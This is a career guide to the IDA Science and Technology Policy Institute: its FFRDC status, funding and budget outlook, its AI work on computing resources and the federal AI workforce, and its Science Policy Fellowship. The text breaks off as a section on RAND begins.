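# The IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute as a Route into AI Policy

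## What STPI is and how it serves the White House

The Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) is a research center that analyzes science and technology questions for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on those subjects. Congress created STPI, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit in Alexandria, Virginia, operates it along with two other centers. The National Science Foundation (NSF) holds the contract and provides the core funding. STPI's researchers work for IDA and are not civil servants, but they take questions directly from White House officials and may see information that the public cannot. They can do this because STPI is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC).

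### How an FFRDC works

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services, describes an FFRDC in section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* as a way to meet a special long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A university, nonprofit or company runs the center, which has a lasting relationship with the government and unusual access to government employees, facilities and data, including sensitive data and other firms' proprietary data. An agency might want such a center for work like the foreign investment reviews that STPI regularly helps OSTP with. OSTP sits on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews certain foreign investments for their effect on national security.

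An ordinary company could use such access to gain an advantage over its rivals, so the access comes with limits. An FFRDC must work in the public interest, disclose its affairs to the agency responsible for it, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, such as a financial stake in a decision on which it advises. It also may not use its access to compete with the private sector. The companion section *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* specifically bars an FFRDC from bidding against non-FFRDCs when a federal agency requests proposals, unless the job is to run an FFRDC. STPI therefore cannot grow by winning open competitions for federal studies and depends on agencies that choose to send it work.

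The agreement between the agency and the center lasts at most five years, and each renewal adds at most five more. Before renewing, the agency must carry out a full review. The Department of Energy's *Part 35* (2025), the model text of a recent rewrite of these rules, sets out what the review must cover:

- whether the agency still needs the work, and how much of it
- whether another source could do it
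- how well the center performs, including its independence and its speed of response
- whether its management keeps costs under control
- whether the center still meets the conditions for setting one up

The head of the agency then decides. An agency that withdraws must offer the center to the other agencies that use it, and if none takes over, the center has to wind down.

### Origins and legal duties

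Congress established the center as the Critical Technologies Institute in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1991, which made OSTP responsible for it. In December 1991, before the institute had properly started, Congress moved that responsibility to NSF. The first $5 million was to come from the Department of Defense, which argued that it lacked the authority to provide the money. *Funding for the Critical Technologies Institute* (1992), issued in May by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, settled the dispute by concluding that Defense could pay.

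The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, managed the institute at first, and IDA replaced it in 2003. In 1998 Congress gave the institute its present name and broadened its duties, which had centered on particular critical technologies, to cover science and technology in general and the whole federal research portfolio. Counsel Stack's *Science and Technology Policy Institute* reproduces the law's amendment history. Congress also abolished a six-member operating committee chaired by the OSTP director and gave OSTP a direct role in the institute's work. The 1992 opinion shows that NSF's role began in 1991, though some accounts, including *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a report for Congress (Blevins, 2023), date it to the 1998 law.

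The current statute, which FindLaw prints in full, gives STPI four duties:

- to assemble timely and authoritative information on developments in science and technology, in the United States and abroad
- to analyze that information, with particular attention to what the federal government's own research portfolio contains
- to start studies of the options for keeping the country strong in science and technology over the long term
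- to give technical support, when the OSTP director asks, to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside advisers, and to federal committees that span several agencies

STPI must also consult widely with industry, universities and nonprofits, and report to the president every year.

### Why NSF holds the contract

The same statute names the NSF director as STPI's sponsor but requires STPI to perform the functions that the OSTP director specifies. NSF is therefore responsible for the contract, and OSTP sets much of the agenda. The acquisition rules use "sponsor" to mean the one agency responsible for an FFRDC, which for STPI is NSF. IDA uses the word for any government body that requests and pays for work, and calls OSTP the "primary sponsor".

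The law doesn't give Congress's reasons for the 1991 change, but it made practical sense because OSTP's budget is so small. By Blevins's figures, OSTP received $6.65 million from Congress in fiscal 2022, while STPI received $4.74 million through NSF. If OSTP had paid for STPI itself, the bill would have taken about 70% of its budget. NSF has a contracting office, and the sum is a tiny share of its research account. Blevins therefore counts NSF's funding of STPI as indirect support for OSTP.

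Other agencies can also commission work from STPI if NSF permits it and the work is suitable for an FFRDC. IDA's *Science and Technology Policy Institute*, a fact sheet from January 2026, lists the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the Departments of Commerce and Energy among STPI's customers. State and local governments and nonprofits can also sponsor research, according to IDA's *How to Sponsor STPI Research*.

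### From a question to a product

A task is a single project under the contract. IDA's *Report to the President* (2024), STPI's annual report for fiscal 2024, describes one that shows the usual sequence. During the COVID-19 pandemic, government, companies and universities pooled their most powerful computers for research. Officials later proposed a standing version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, for future emergencies. To find out how such a reserve would work in a crisis and what each agency would do, OSTP asked STPI to run a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through their response to an invented emergency.

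STPI's staff wrote three exercises around two scenarios, then ran a full-day session with people from nine government agencies, three FFRDCs and two academic institutions. The after-action report proposed roles for the reserve, including coordinating the response and keeping information on available computing power. It also identified gaps in the agencies' legal authority to cooperate as a major obstacle. STPI recommended a second, more tactical exercise and a wider guest list that would include industry and disaster specialists.

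The money for the work STPI does at OSTP's request comes mainly from NSF's core funding, although IDA does not publish a bill for each task. Other agencies normally pay for the studies they want. NSF can also request studies for itself. When it asked what a new deep-sea drilling ship would cost, STPI's researchers gathered data on comparable vessels, interviewed naval architects and toured the old ship in port before delivering an estimate.

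It is less clear whether STPI's researchers can publish their findings. IDA holds the copyright in the annual report, and the government has a license to reproduce it. Neither the statute nor the terms a sponsoring agreement must include give the researchers a right to publish. The public often sees their work under another name. For example, a presidential memorandum required OSTP to publish a report every two years on scientific integrity in federal agencies. STPI helped collect the agencies' information, analyzed it and helped prepare the text, and OSTP published the report under its own name in July 2024. In the annual report, the director promises OSTP and the agencies "complete discretion".

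This closeness to OSTP also ties STPI's subjects to the administration's politics, so a different administration will probably send it different questions. IDA describes frequent meetings with OSTP's director and staff and a "flexible tasking process" that keeps the work on the office's priorities. In fiscal 2024, under President Biden, those priorities included a research plan on environmental justice, for which STPI analyzed public comments.

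### Staff and leadership

STPI had about 40 full-time employees in 2022, according to Blevins. Most of the researchers' degrees are in mathematics, the physical and life sciences, and engineering, with smaller numbers in law, social science, communication and history, according to the 2024 annual report. The January 2026 fact sheet also lists economists, and it describes most researchers as holding a master's degree or a doctorate. STPI can also borrow researchers from IDA's much more defense-oriented Systems and Analyses Center, which supports the Office of the Secretary of War.

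Asha Balakrishnan became STPI's director on October 25, 2025, according to IDA's announcement, *Asha Balakrishnan Named Director, Science and Technology Policy Institute* (2025). She succeeded Kristen Kulinowski, who had led STPI since 2021.

### The contract and the money

IDA won the contract in December 2003. *NSFOIA0408601*, the contract's record on the commercial tracker HigherGov, shows an open competition with three bids. The contract sets the general terms, and agencies order each piece of work separately, paying IDA's costs plus a fixed fee. The first ordering period was one year, but NSF has since extended it to December 3, 2028.

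By February 6, 2026, agencies had legally committed about $175.2 million under the contract, or roughly $7.9 million a year on average. A government notice, NSF's *Science and Technology Policy Institute* (2013), confirms the contract number and IDA's role as operator. It also announces a five-year extension in November 2013, which NSF justified awarding without a new open competition. The dollar total and the 2028 date come from HigherGov's data.

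Two features of the contract matter to prospective staff. STPI needs a steady flow of new orders, because those open in February 2026 had only about $3.5 million left, less than half a year's work at the average rate. NSF must also review the center before extending the agreement again, so a decision should be due by December 2028, when anyone who started a two-year post in 2027 would still be there.

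NSF's budget line for STPI is smaller than $7.9 million because other agencies also pay for STPI's work. *Integrative Activities (IA)*, a chapter of NSF's fiscal 2021 budget request, lists $4.74 million for fiscal 2019. The latest figures are in NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

| Fiscal year | NSF funding for STPI | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.74 million | Actual | NSF |
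| 2021 | $4.55 million | Requested | NSF |
| 2022 | $4.74 million | Funded | Blevins |
| 2023 | $5.68 million | Requested | Blevins |
| 2025 | $5.35 million | Current plan | NSF |
| 2026 | To be determined | As of April 2026 | NSF |
| 2027 | $2.30 million | Requested | NSF |

The two sets of numbers are roughly consistent. A $4.74 million line is 60% of the $7.9 million average, and of the spending that HigherGov traces to particular accounts, 62% comes from NSF's research account. HigherGov's breakdown appears to cover well under half of the contract's total, so the split between NSF and other sources is approximate.

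### The dispute over NSF's budget

The $2.30 million request would cut STPI's line by 57% from fiscal 2025. The administration asked for about $4 billion for NSF as a whole in fiscal 2027, which Zhang (2026), in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, calculated as a 54% cut from the year before. Several programs listed beside STPI, including NSF's evaluation office and its planning and policy support, would get nothing.

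Congress has already rejected one such proposal. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF. The House committee's bill would have provided $7.0 billion and the Senate committee's $9.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), and the final law provided $8.75 billion.

The fiscal 2027 figure was still undecided in early December 2026. Fiscal 2027 began in October under a stopgap law that runs to December 11 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). In November, Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase for NSF, while House appropriators backed a 20% cut (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Both proposals are far above the administration's request.

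A good budget for NSF would not guarantee one for STPI. Congress generally sets totals for large accounts and gives instructions on only some of the programs inside them, so NSF decides much of how the money is divided. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's research account was the same size in fiscal 2026 as in 2024, yet its six traditional research directorates lost $860 million. Part of that money went to Integrative Activities, the heading that contains STPI. This is mildly encouraging, but STPI made up only about 1% of that heading in fiscal 2025, and the increase may have gone entirely to other programs. The statute offers limited protection because it requires that the institute exist but sets no minimum budget.

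If NSF's share fell from $5.35 million to $2.30 million while other agencies kept paying about $3.2 million a year (the gap between the contract's average and NSF's usual line), STPI's income would drop by a little over a third. STPI's main cost is presumably its people, so it would be hard to absorb that loss without cutting staff or hiring less. Other agencies might order more work to fill the gap, or less if their own budgets shrank. These budget documents include neither STPI's fiscal 2026 allocation nor a staffing plan for a smaller budget, so a candidate would have to ask STPI directly.

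## What STPI has done on AI and other emerging technologies

Most of STPI's public work on AI concerns whether the United States has the computing power, university programs and trained people that AI requires, and very little concerns the dangers of advanced AI. The main client for this work has been NSF rather than OSTP. NSF commissioned two of the main projects because Congress had ordered the studies in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law on semiconductor manufacturing and federal research.

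### Computing and universities

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a federal effort to give researchers and students access to computing, data and AI tools. A 2020 law required NSF and OSTP to lead a task force on the idea. In its final report, in January 2023, the task force suggested starting with a pilot, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators across the nation*.

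STPI has worked on NAIRR at several stages. A January 2026 IDA fact sheet lists a project on its "feasibility and advisability", the question the task force had to answer, so STPI probably helped the task force. Agencies then formed a working group, and NSF asked STPI to assess what existing technical and research resources offered and how to combine them to meet NAIRR's goals. NSF launched the pilot in January 2024 and issued a request for information (RFI), a public call for comments, to learn what prospective users wanted from it, with replies due by March 8. STPI analyzed the replies, gave a briefing in July and delivered a report in October 2024. IDA does not say what NSF did with the results, and the report is missing from STPI's *Publications* page.

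The study of AI research capacity was one of the two that Congress ordered. NSF wanted to know which universities produce significant peer-reviewed AI research, what makes that possible, and how other universities could do the same. It also asked how such universities are spread across the country and how they bring more people into the field. STPI's researchers analyzed publication records, reviewed earlier studies and interviewed university leaders and scientists. They combined this with public data on each university's resources, faculty, enrollment and research funding. IDA's annual report for fiscal 2024 describes the questions and methods but gives no findings or delivery date.

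STPI helped PCAST, the president's outside science advisers, with OSTP as the client. In fiscal 2024 PCAST issued *Supercharging Research: Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Meet Global Challenges*, one of four reports STPI contributed to that year. IDA describes the work on the four collectively as "technical input, writing, or review", so STPI's staff may have drafted parts of the AI report or only checked it.

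### Counting the government's AI workers

The best-documented project began with a practical question from Congress: does the government need a scholarship-for-service program in AI? Such a program pays for students' degrees in return for a period of government work. NSF already runs one for cybersecurity, called CyberCorps. NSF had to report to Congress in coordination with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, and it asked STPI for three analyses:

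- the size, makeup and educational requirements of the federal AI workforce
- the capacity of colleges and universities to produce graduates with AI skills
- the need for an AI program modeled on CyberCorps

STPI briefed NSF on its preliminary findings in September 2023, prepared a report on each topic in fiscal 2024, and helped develop NSF's own report, *Artificial Intelligence Scholarship for Service Initiative* (2024), which went to Congress in May 2024. The NSF report acknowledges STPI's "background research" in a single sentence, so readers cannot tell exactly which parts of the analysis are STPI's.

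The first difficulty was that the government had no job category for AI. The report defined the federal AI workforce as everyone in government who has or uses AI or machine learning skills, or does AI tasks, whatever their job title or degree. It then used three methods to estimate the size and character of that group. One treated certain federal occupations as a rough stand-in for AI work. Another drew on online profiles of federal workers from Lightcast, a company that sells labor market data. The third, which produced the main estimate, worked occupation by occupation:

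1. Find the share of recent job announcements in an occupation that mention AI or machine learning, using USAJOBS, the government's hiring site.
2. Multiply that share by the number of people in the occupation in March 2023.
3. Add up the results for all civilian occupations.
4. Extend the civilian rate to the military and intelligence agencies, adjusting it with Defense Department figures on cyber staff.

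By this method, 1,072 of the government's 9,957 computer scientists, or about 11%, counted as AI workers. The share in information technology management was only 1.4%, but that occupation is so large that it had 1,287 AI workers. The civilian total was 7,434 and the military and intelligence estimate was 3,010, for a combined 10,444. NSF told Congress that at least 10,000 federal personnel work with AI or have AI skills. When the search terms also covered data, software and computing, the total rose to about 88,000.

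These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. The method assumes that new job announcements resemble the existing staff, so an occupation that has just begun hiring for AI will seem to have more AI workers than it does. But the keyword search missed some relevant announcements, which NSF expected to make the count too low. The data predate President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which started a federal push to hire AI specialists.

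The forecasts are even weaker. One scenario assumed that the AI workforce would grow by 17.6% in five years, which implied 730 to 1,100 new hires in 2028, including 400 to 600 recent graduates entering civilian jobs. The other assumed that the workforce would double, which implied 2,300 to 3,400 new hires that year, including 1,200 to 1,900 such graduates. The threefold gap comes from the growth assumption, and neither scenario allowed for government staff cuts.

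The study found 169 AI programs at 118 colleges and universities in early 2024. The 146 universities with the highest research activity, 3.4% of all institutions, offered 54% of the programs. Too few US citizens and permanent residents with master's degrees or doctorates in AI were likely to enter federal service in 2028 to meet projected demand, because most AI graduates go to private companies. Universities said hiring and keeping faculty was their main obstacle to teaching more students.

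NSF told Congress that the government needed AI scholarships, money to help universities expand their teaching, and fellowships for graduate students. Students could receive support for up to three years and would have to work for the government for the same length of time. NSF judged the program feasible because it could reuse CyberCorps procedures. The evidence that scholarships would change students' choices was weaker than the evidence of a shortage, and came partly from interviews at 11 institutions, where five interviewees called such a program an important incentive to enter federal service.

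The study also found that FFRDCs advertised about 3,000 AI-focused jobs a year, three times as many as the government itself, although they employ only about 150,000 people. But most of these jobs are presumably technical rather than in policy, because FFRDCs include the big national laboratories.

A White House task force on AI hiring recommended in April 2024 that NSF create the scholarship program and build on the forthcoming report. STPI also analyzed survey data for OPM's competency model for AI work, which describes the skills such jobs require. OPM published the model that same month.

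The scholarship project also paid for a follow-up. In March 2025, NSF brought 18 faculty members and administrators to its headquarters to discuss how to teach AI in other fields, such as agriculture, energy and education. STPI researchers ran the discussions, and five of them summarized the results in *Building Educational Capacity in AI Across Disciplines* (Grumbling, Goldman and colleagues, 2025). The participants disagreed about how to divide a joint degree between AI and the other subject. Some wanted more theory and others more application, and many thought the balance should depend on the institution. They named competition with industry for faculty, limited computing and uncertain funding as barriers. The summary records these views without testing them, and 18 people cannot represent American higher education. In July 2026, the Computing Research Association's *AI Integration in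 Interdisciplinary Academic Programs* (2026) referred readers to it for a more detailed discussion.

### Earlier work on AI

STPI's older AI projects were more varied. In 2019 and 2020 its researchers published two papers on how much the United States and China spend on AI research and development. In December 2020 they wrote a report for the Department of Health and Human Services on reducing the risks of AI and other advanced analytic methods while promoting their benefits. Its title is the only one on STPI's *Publications* page that refers to AI risks. OSTP later sought public comments on the use and governance of biometric technologies, which identify or assess people from physical traits such as their faces. STPI published a summary of the comments in March 2022.

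STPI may also have supported the National AI Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts that advises the president. In 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it intended to give IDA the job without a competition, under STPI's contract. FedScoop's *Institute for Defense Analyses expected to support National AI Advisory Committee* reported that from September 2022 to September 2023 IDA would do research for the committee's working groups, prepare fact sheets and draft the committee's report.

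It is unclear whether NIST made the award. IDA's annual report for fiscal 2023 covers most of that period. Its section on emerging technologies describes help for the equivalent committee on quantum technology but does not mention the AI committee.

### Quantum, biotechnology and foreign investment

STPI's quantum work is closer to White House strategy than most of its AI work. In fiscal 2023, its researchers studied the quantum workforce and helped the advisory committee write a report on renewing the National Quantum Initiative, the federal quantum research program. The next year they studied quantum networking, which links quantum devices so they can exchange information. They described American facilities and investments to the committee for its September 2024 report. They also cataloged test networks around the world and compared countries' research output and international collaborations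 for OSTP's quantum office. The comparison was meant to inform a new federal strategy that the CHIPS and Science Act had called for.

In computing, the National Strategic Computing Reserve exercise is unusual because its after-action report is public; STPI published it in December 2024. STPI also helps OSTP with its reviews of foreign investment. IDA mentions this work in both annual reports but gives no cases or findings. Some of the reviews may well involve AI companies, but this can't be confirmed from public sources.

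The projects most closely related to the misuse of advanced AI are in biotechnology. In fiscal 2023 OSTP was revising its policy on biological research that could cause harm if misapplied. STPI interviewed scientists and biosafety officers, analyzed public comments and wrote eight hypothetical research proposals to reveal gaps in the draft rules. It also interviewed companies that make custom organisms or run "cloud labs" (automated laboratories that customers control over the internet) and suggested ways to improve biosecurity.

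The following year OSTP asked whether formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified, could help secure the software that runs such laboratories. The concern was that malicious users might gain access to a combination of biological data, automated production and, in some cases, AI. STPI reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and summarized the obstacles to adopting formal methods. This was a kind of technical safety work, though it dealt with the laboratories' software rather than the behavior of AI models.

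### Work since mid-2025

Little is public about what STPI has done on AI since the workshop summary. No known public record shows it had a role in the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 program for AI policy, or in federal work on AI standards. IDA's January 2026 fact sheet lists NIST, which works on those standards, as a sponsor, but not what NIST commissioned. The sheet's AI examples, both undated, are the NAIRR project and an assessment of the effects of investment in AI and nanotechnology. It also lists a study of supply-chain chokepoints in critical technologies. A paper on the space industry's workforce, which STPI's director wrote with a colleague and a government analyst, is probably recent. It appears without a date in *IDA in the Research Community*, IDA's list of staff activities mostly from 2025.

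There is also no sign that STPI is involved in the Genesis Mission, the administration's effort to speed up science with AI and the national laboratories' data and equipment. In a report to the president in *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), OSTP's director gives the main tasks to the Department of Energy, its laboratories and partner companies. His discussion of how to carry out the mission does not mention STPI.

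Other parts of Kratsios's agenda suit STPI better. He wants science agencies to run controlled experiments on how they review and fund research. STPI has done similar evaluations, including one of a National Institutes of Health trial that hid applicants' identities from reviewers. But he wants the agencies to create their own units for this, so they might hire STPI to help or do without it.

### AI's share of STPI's work

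The fiscal 2024 annual report is the best public basis for estimating the share of STPI's projects that involve AI. Three of its 47 project entries, or about 6%, have AI in the title: NAIRR, research capacity and the scholarship study. Three more involve AI: the support for PCAST, the cloud-lab software study, and a Department of Labor project that tested AI tools for tracking workers' skills. Including them raises the share to about 13%.

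| Heading in the fiscal 2024 report | Projects | With AI in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Federal science and technology enterprise | 12 | 0 |
| Biosciences and public health | 8 | 0 |
| Environment | 8 | 0 |
| Agency program development and evaluations | 6 | 0 |
| Emerging technologies and technology transfer | 5 | 3 |
| Space technology and policy | 4 | 0 |
| STEM education, workforce and talent | 4 | 0 |

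By this count, STPI did only slightly less work on AI than on space or STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) education. It did much more work on health than the health heading suggests, because five of the six agency evaluations were for parts of the National Institutes of Health. The count also covers an unusually strong year for AI. In fiscal 2023, by contrast, only one of the four entries in the emerging technologies section, the scholarship study, was about AI. STPI's *Publications* page lists roughly 140 titles going back to 2004, including more than two dozen about space and three about AI.

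These counts don't measure staff time or money, so a two-year study that produced three reports counts the same as a short literature review. IDA describes its annual reports as highlights, so they leave some projects out. The publications page is also incomplete. Its newest entry is from March 2025, and it lacks STPI's three background reports for the scholarship study and the workshop summary, which IDA has published elsewhere. Sponsors receive the work first, and some of it never becomes public.

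Even with those gaps, the AI work clearly centers on infrastructure (NAIRR), people and teaching (the scholarship study and the workshop), and research (the capacity study and PCAST's report). Nothing in the fiscal 2024 report or on the publications page appears to deal with losing control of AI systems, testing models for dangerous abilities or regulating the companies that build the most powerful ones. IDA as a whole offers to evaluate and assure AI systems for agencies, according to its *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, but STPI's public projects include none of this work.

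STPI could be doing such work privately, since a White House office might well want confidential advice on it, but applicants who care mainly about these risks have no public evidence that it is.

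## Entry-level jobs at STPI and the case for starting there

STPI's main job for new graduates is the Science Policy Fellowship, a two-year, full-time salaried post with benefits. Applicants need a recent bachelor's or master's degree but no policy experience. People with doctorates can't apply, but STPI hires them as research analysts and pays them much more.

The fellowship is easy to confuse with the Science & Technology Policy Fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which are for established scientists and engineers. STPI's fellows are junior employees of IDA who do research for government clients. AAAS places most of its fellows inside government for a year or more (AAAS, 2026). Of the 148 in its 2025–26 class, 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress. AAAS also planned a group of fellows for 2026–27 to work on AI in the legislative branch,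 according to Vanderbilt's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025), so its program is also worth considering for a scientist with a doctorate and an interest in AI.

### Who can apply

According to IDA's *Who Should Apply*, applicants for the 2026 cohort with only a bachelor's degree needed one dated between May 2024 and July 2026. Those who held or were studying for a master's needed a bachelor's degree dated between May 2023 and July 2025. The date of the master's made no difference, so someone who finished college in 2021, worked for three years and completed a master's in 2026 was ineligible.

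Both graduation date ranges moved forward by a year between the 2025 and 2026 cohorts. If they do so again, applicants for 2027 will need a bachelor's degree earned between May 2025 and July 2027, or between May 2024 and July 2026 if they have or are pursuing a master's.

IDA accepts degrees in engineering, computer science, mathematics, statistics, and the physical, life, social and learning sciences. Fellows must be US citizens, undergo a security investigation and be eligible for access to classified information.

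### How STPI selects fellows

According to IDA, applications open each fall and STPI makes its selections the following spring. IDA's *Science Policy Fellowship* lists a January 6 deadline for the 2025 cohort, and the deadline for the 2026 cohort was January 7. No notice for the 2027 cohort was visible in early December 2026. It may be late, but another early January deadline would leave applicants only a few weeks, so it is worth emailing the program now.

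IDA's *What To Expect* asks applicants for:

- a resume
- a statement of up to 500 words on why they want to work in science and technology policy and what makes them a good candidate
- a writing sample of up to 2,500 words
- transcripts, which can be unofficial

Only finalists need letters of recommendation. They need two academic letters, which the recommenders must send directly to STPI. For the 2025 cohort, IDA allowed twice as many words for both the statement and the writing sample, and asked every applicant for letters (*2025 Science Policy Fellowship*).

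STPI reviews applications in February and brings finalists to Washington late that month or in early March. The interview lasts a full day and includes a group project and interviews with the selection committee, according to IDA's FAQ page, *Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI) Fellowship*. The 2025 notice also listed a 30-minute presentation on an assigned topic. Fellows typically start in mid-July.

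It is unclear how many people STPI hires. IDA's *STPI Science Policy Fellows* says there is a new cohort every year but lists only two current fellows, both of whom joined in 2024. The list was the same in February 2026, seven months after the 2025 cohort should have started. IDA may have failed to update the page, which is out of date now, since a two-year post that began in 2024 should have ended by this summer. But STPI may also have hired nobody in 2025. Because NSF's funding for STPI is in doubt, applicants should ask how many fellows started in 2025 and 2026, and whether funding is secure for the full two years.

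### Pay and benefits

A job board's copy of IDA's *2025 Science Policy Fellowship* lists pay of $70,000 to $81,000 a year. IDA pays different rates in the first and second years, and to "Baccalaureate Fellows" and "Science Policy Fellows", so the range probably runs from a first-year fellow with a bachelor's degree to a second-year fellow with a master's. Pay for the 2026 cohort does not appear to be public.

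The benefits in 2025 were generous for a first job. IDA contributed 11% of salary to retirement, or about $7,700 to $8,900 a year on those salaries. It also offered 20 days of paid time off, six weeks of fully paid parental leave, reimbursement for relocation and tuition, and $300 a month toward commuting. A 2026 notice for a different STPI job lists a 10% retirement contribution, so fellows may now get slightly less.

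Because IDA is a nonprofit, its employees can also use Public Service Loan Forgiveness, a federal program that cancels the rest of a borrower's federal student debt after ten years of qualifying payments. A fellowship can count for two of those years.

### What a fellow does on a project

Fellows work in teams with STPI's researchers. They help decide how to answer the client's question, review what others have written about it, and collect and analyze data. Then they help write the memo or report and present the findings. According to IDA, their methods may include surveys, interviews, databases, statistics and data visualization. A former fellow who worked at STPI from 2017 to 2019 describes a similar sequence in *Science Policy*: a literature review, interviews and project-specific analysis, followed by briefings and formal publications.

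A fellow can earn author credit on a report about AI for a federal agency. Grumbling and colleagues' summary of NSF's March 2025 workshop on AI teaching lists Erin Saybolt, whom IDA has also listed as a fellow, as an author. The summary came out two months after the workshop. Saybolt's exact part in it isn't public.

Fellows do not choose their topics. IDA assigns projects based on what sponsors need, although it often considers a fellow's experience and expertise. It also encourages fellows to work outside the subject they studied. A computer science graduate therefore has a better chance than most of joining an AI project, but no guarantee. AI projects made up 6% to 13% of STPI's projects in fiscal 2024. At that share, a fellow assigned at random to six projects would have roughly even odds of never working on AI.

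Fellows have a little room to pursue their own interests. In 2021 the program offered each fellow one independent research project, according to Colorado College's *Science Policy Fellowship at Institute for Defense Analyses* (2021). The 2025 notice does not include that offer, but IDA still encourages fellows to pursue independent research related to their tasks and to aim for a journal article or conference paper. A fellow assigned to a study of university computing could perhaps write a paper on access to AI chips. A paper on controlling advanced AI would be harder to connect to STPI's public work.

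Fellows also do not make policy, because STPI is an FFRDC and its staff provide analysis for the officials who make the decisions. Fellows often meet sponsors at team meetings and presentations, and may talk with policymakers at high-level meetings. Someone who wants to negotiate a bill's text or decide what an agency should do would have to work in Congress or at the agency.

### Jobs for people with more training

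STPI advertised at least two research jobs in 2026, and IDA may have filled both since.

| Post | Minimum qualifications | Bottom of pay range | Advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research analyst, science policy (entry level) | Doctorate; or master's and 6 years' experience; or bachelor's and 8 years' | $112,924 | About April 2026 |
| Research analyst, space | Doctorate and 3 years' experience; or terminal master's or law degree and 8 years' | $112,924 | By June 2026 |

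Entry-level analysts do some of the same work as fellows, such as literature reviews and report writing, but with less supervision. They choose a study's methods and may lead projects, according to IDA's *Research Analyst*. An earlier version of IDA's *Research Analyst* required a doctorate or its equivalent, so the routes through experience seem to be new. IDA especially encouraged applications from people interested in technology transfer, space, applied policy research or social science, and did not mention AI.

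The second job, IDA's *Research Analyst* for space policy, is more specialized. It calls for a degree in engineering, physics, a space-related science or space law, and proven ability to guide project teams. Both jobs have the same pay range, which extends to $263,335, but IDA cautions that it rarely hires anyone near the top. The bottom of the range is a better guide to what a new PhD would earn, and it is 39% more than the highest fellowship salary in the 2025 posting.

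These requirements also make it hard for a fellow to stay at STPI. A fellow who arrives with a bachelor's degree leaves with two years' experience, which is six years less than the entry-level analyst job requires. A fellow with a master's is four years short, unless earlier work counts. The usual way back would be a doctorate. IDA's *STPI Research Staff*, an older, undated list, shows that 20 of the 22 researchers have doctorates. Three had been AAAS fellows before they joined, and none of the biographies lists STPI's own fellowship.

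IDA also has two programs that are not specific to STPI. According to IDA, its Data Science Fellowship gives recent graduates quantitative work on national security, which can include machine learning. The Summer Associates Program pays students about to enter their last year of college to work for 10 to 12 weeks in Virginia or Washington. Grand Valley State University's *IDA Summer Associates Program* lists a minimum grade average of 3.3 and an online event about the program on January 25, 2027. Either program could help someone find out whether this sort of research suits them, but the subject is mostly defense.

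### Where fellows go next

STPI encourages its fellows to pursue an advanced degree or another job that advances their careers. According to IDA, some former fellows have gone on to graduate study in evaluation, law, and science and technology studies, and others have worked in nonprofits, management consulting, and science writing. The list includes no government jobs, which is surprising for an institute that works so closely with the White House, but it is short and undated, and IDA presents it only as examples.

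Morgan Livingston's career is the clearest public example of a move from the fellowship into AI policy. Livingston studied data science and privacy engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and supported White House and federal AI policy as an STPI fellow, according to TechCongress' *Morgan Livingston*. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places people with technical skills in congressional offices, placed Livingston with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in its June 2022 class, according to its *June 2023 Congressional Innovation Fellows*.

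Livingston later joined the finance team of a quantum computing company and now writes about how science governance should adapt if AI speeds up research, according to Roots of Progress Institute's *Morgan Livingston* (2026).

Livingston's career shows that an STPI fellow can do AI work and then move to Congress, but not how often that happens or how much the fellowship helped. Livingston had also researched privacy law at Stanford and quantum computing at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, and had worked for a cybersecurity company, and might have reached the Senate without the fellowship. Former fellows who left policy are also harder to find, because organizations tend to publish the biographies of people who went on to interesting jobs.

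IDA publishes no placement rate, and examples of fellows moving directly to OSTP are hard to find. Applicants can get better evidence by asking STPI what job each fellow in the last two or three cohorts took right after the fellowship, and by contacting some of those fellows directly.

### The case for starting at STPI

STPI's strongest advantage is that it pays new graduates with no policy experience to work on teams that answer questions from the White House and federal agencies. They can learn how officials frame a problem, what evidence they ask for and how an agency uses outside analysis. Many people who want to work on AI policy have never seen this firsthand. Two years is long enough to follow several projects from the first question to the final briefing.

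The claim that fellows get early contact with federal clients is plausible, though most of the evidence comes from IDA. STPI is so small that a junior member of a project team is unlikely to be far from the client. However, there are no public figures on how often fellows speak to officials, or how senior those officials are. On an AI project, the client is more likely to be NSF than the White House.

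The case for broad training is better supported, because the former fellow's account matches IDA's. The methods fellows learn are useful well beyond the subjects they study. For example, someone who helped estimate the size of the federal AI workforce would be better prepared to question the numbers in other AI policy reports. But fellows probably won't learn how to test an AI model or judge a company's safety plan.

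A fellow may also leave with a published report to show the next employer. Saybolt's example shows this can happen on an AI project, but it is hard to tell how common it is because STPI's list of publications gives authors' names without their job titles. Some work stays private or appears under an agency's name, so a fellow could do excellent work for two years and have little of it to show. Candidates should ask how many recent fellows left with their name on a public report.

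Applicants need little experience, but that doesn't make the fellowship easy to get. IDA publishes no acceptance rate, and the cohorts may be very small. Both fellows on IDA's list had done research as undergraduates. One, an astronomy graduate, had been a space policy intern at the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The other had written a thesis on how austerity affected research publications in Brazil. Neither had much work experience, but both could show that they had already thought about science or policy. An applicant without a policy internship could do the same with a good writing sample.

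## The case for RAND or another federally funded center instead

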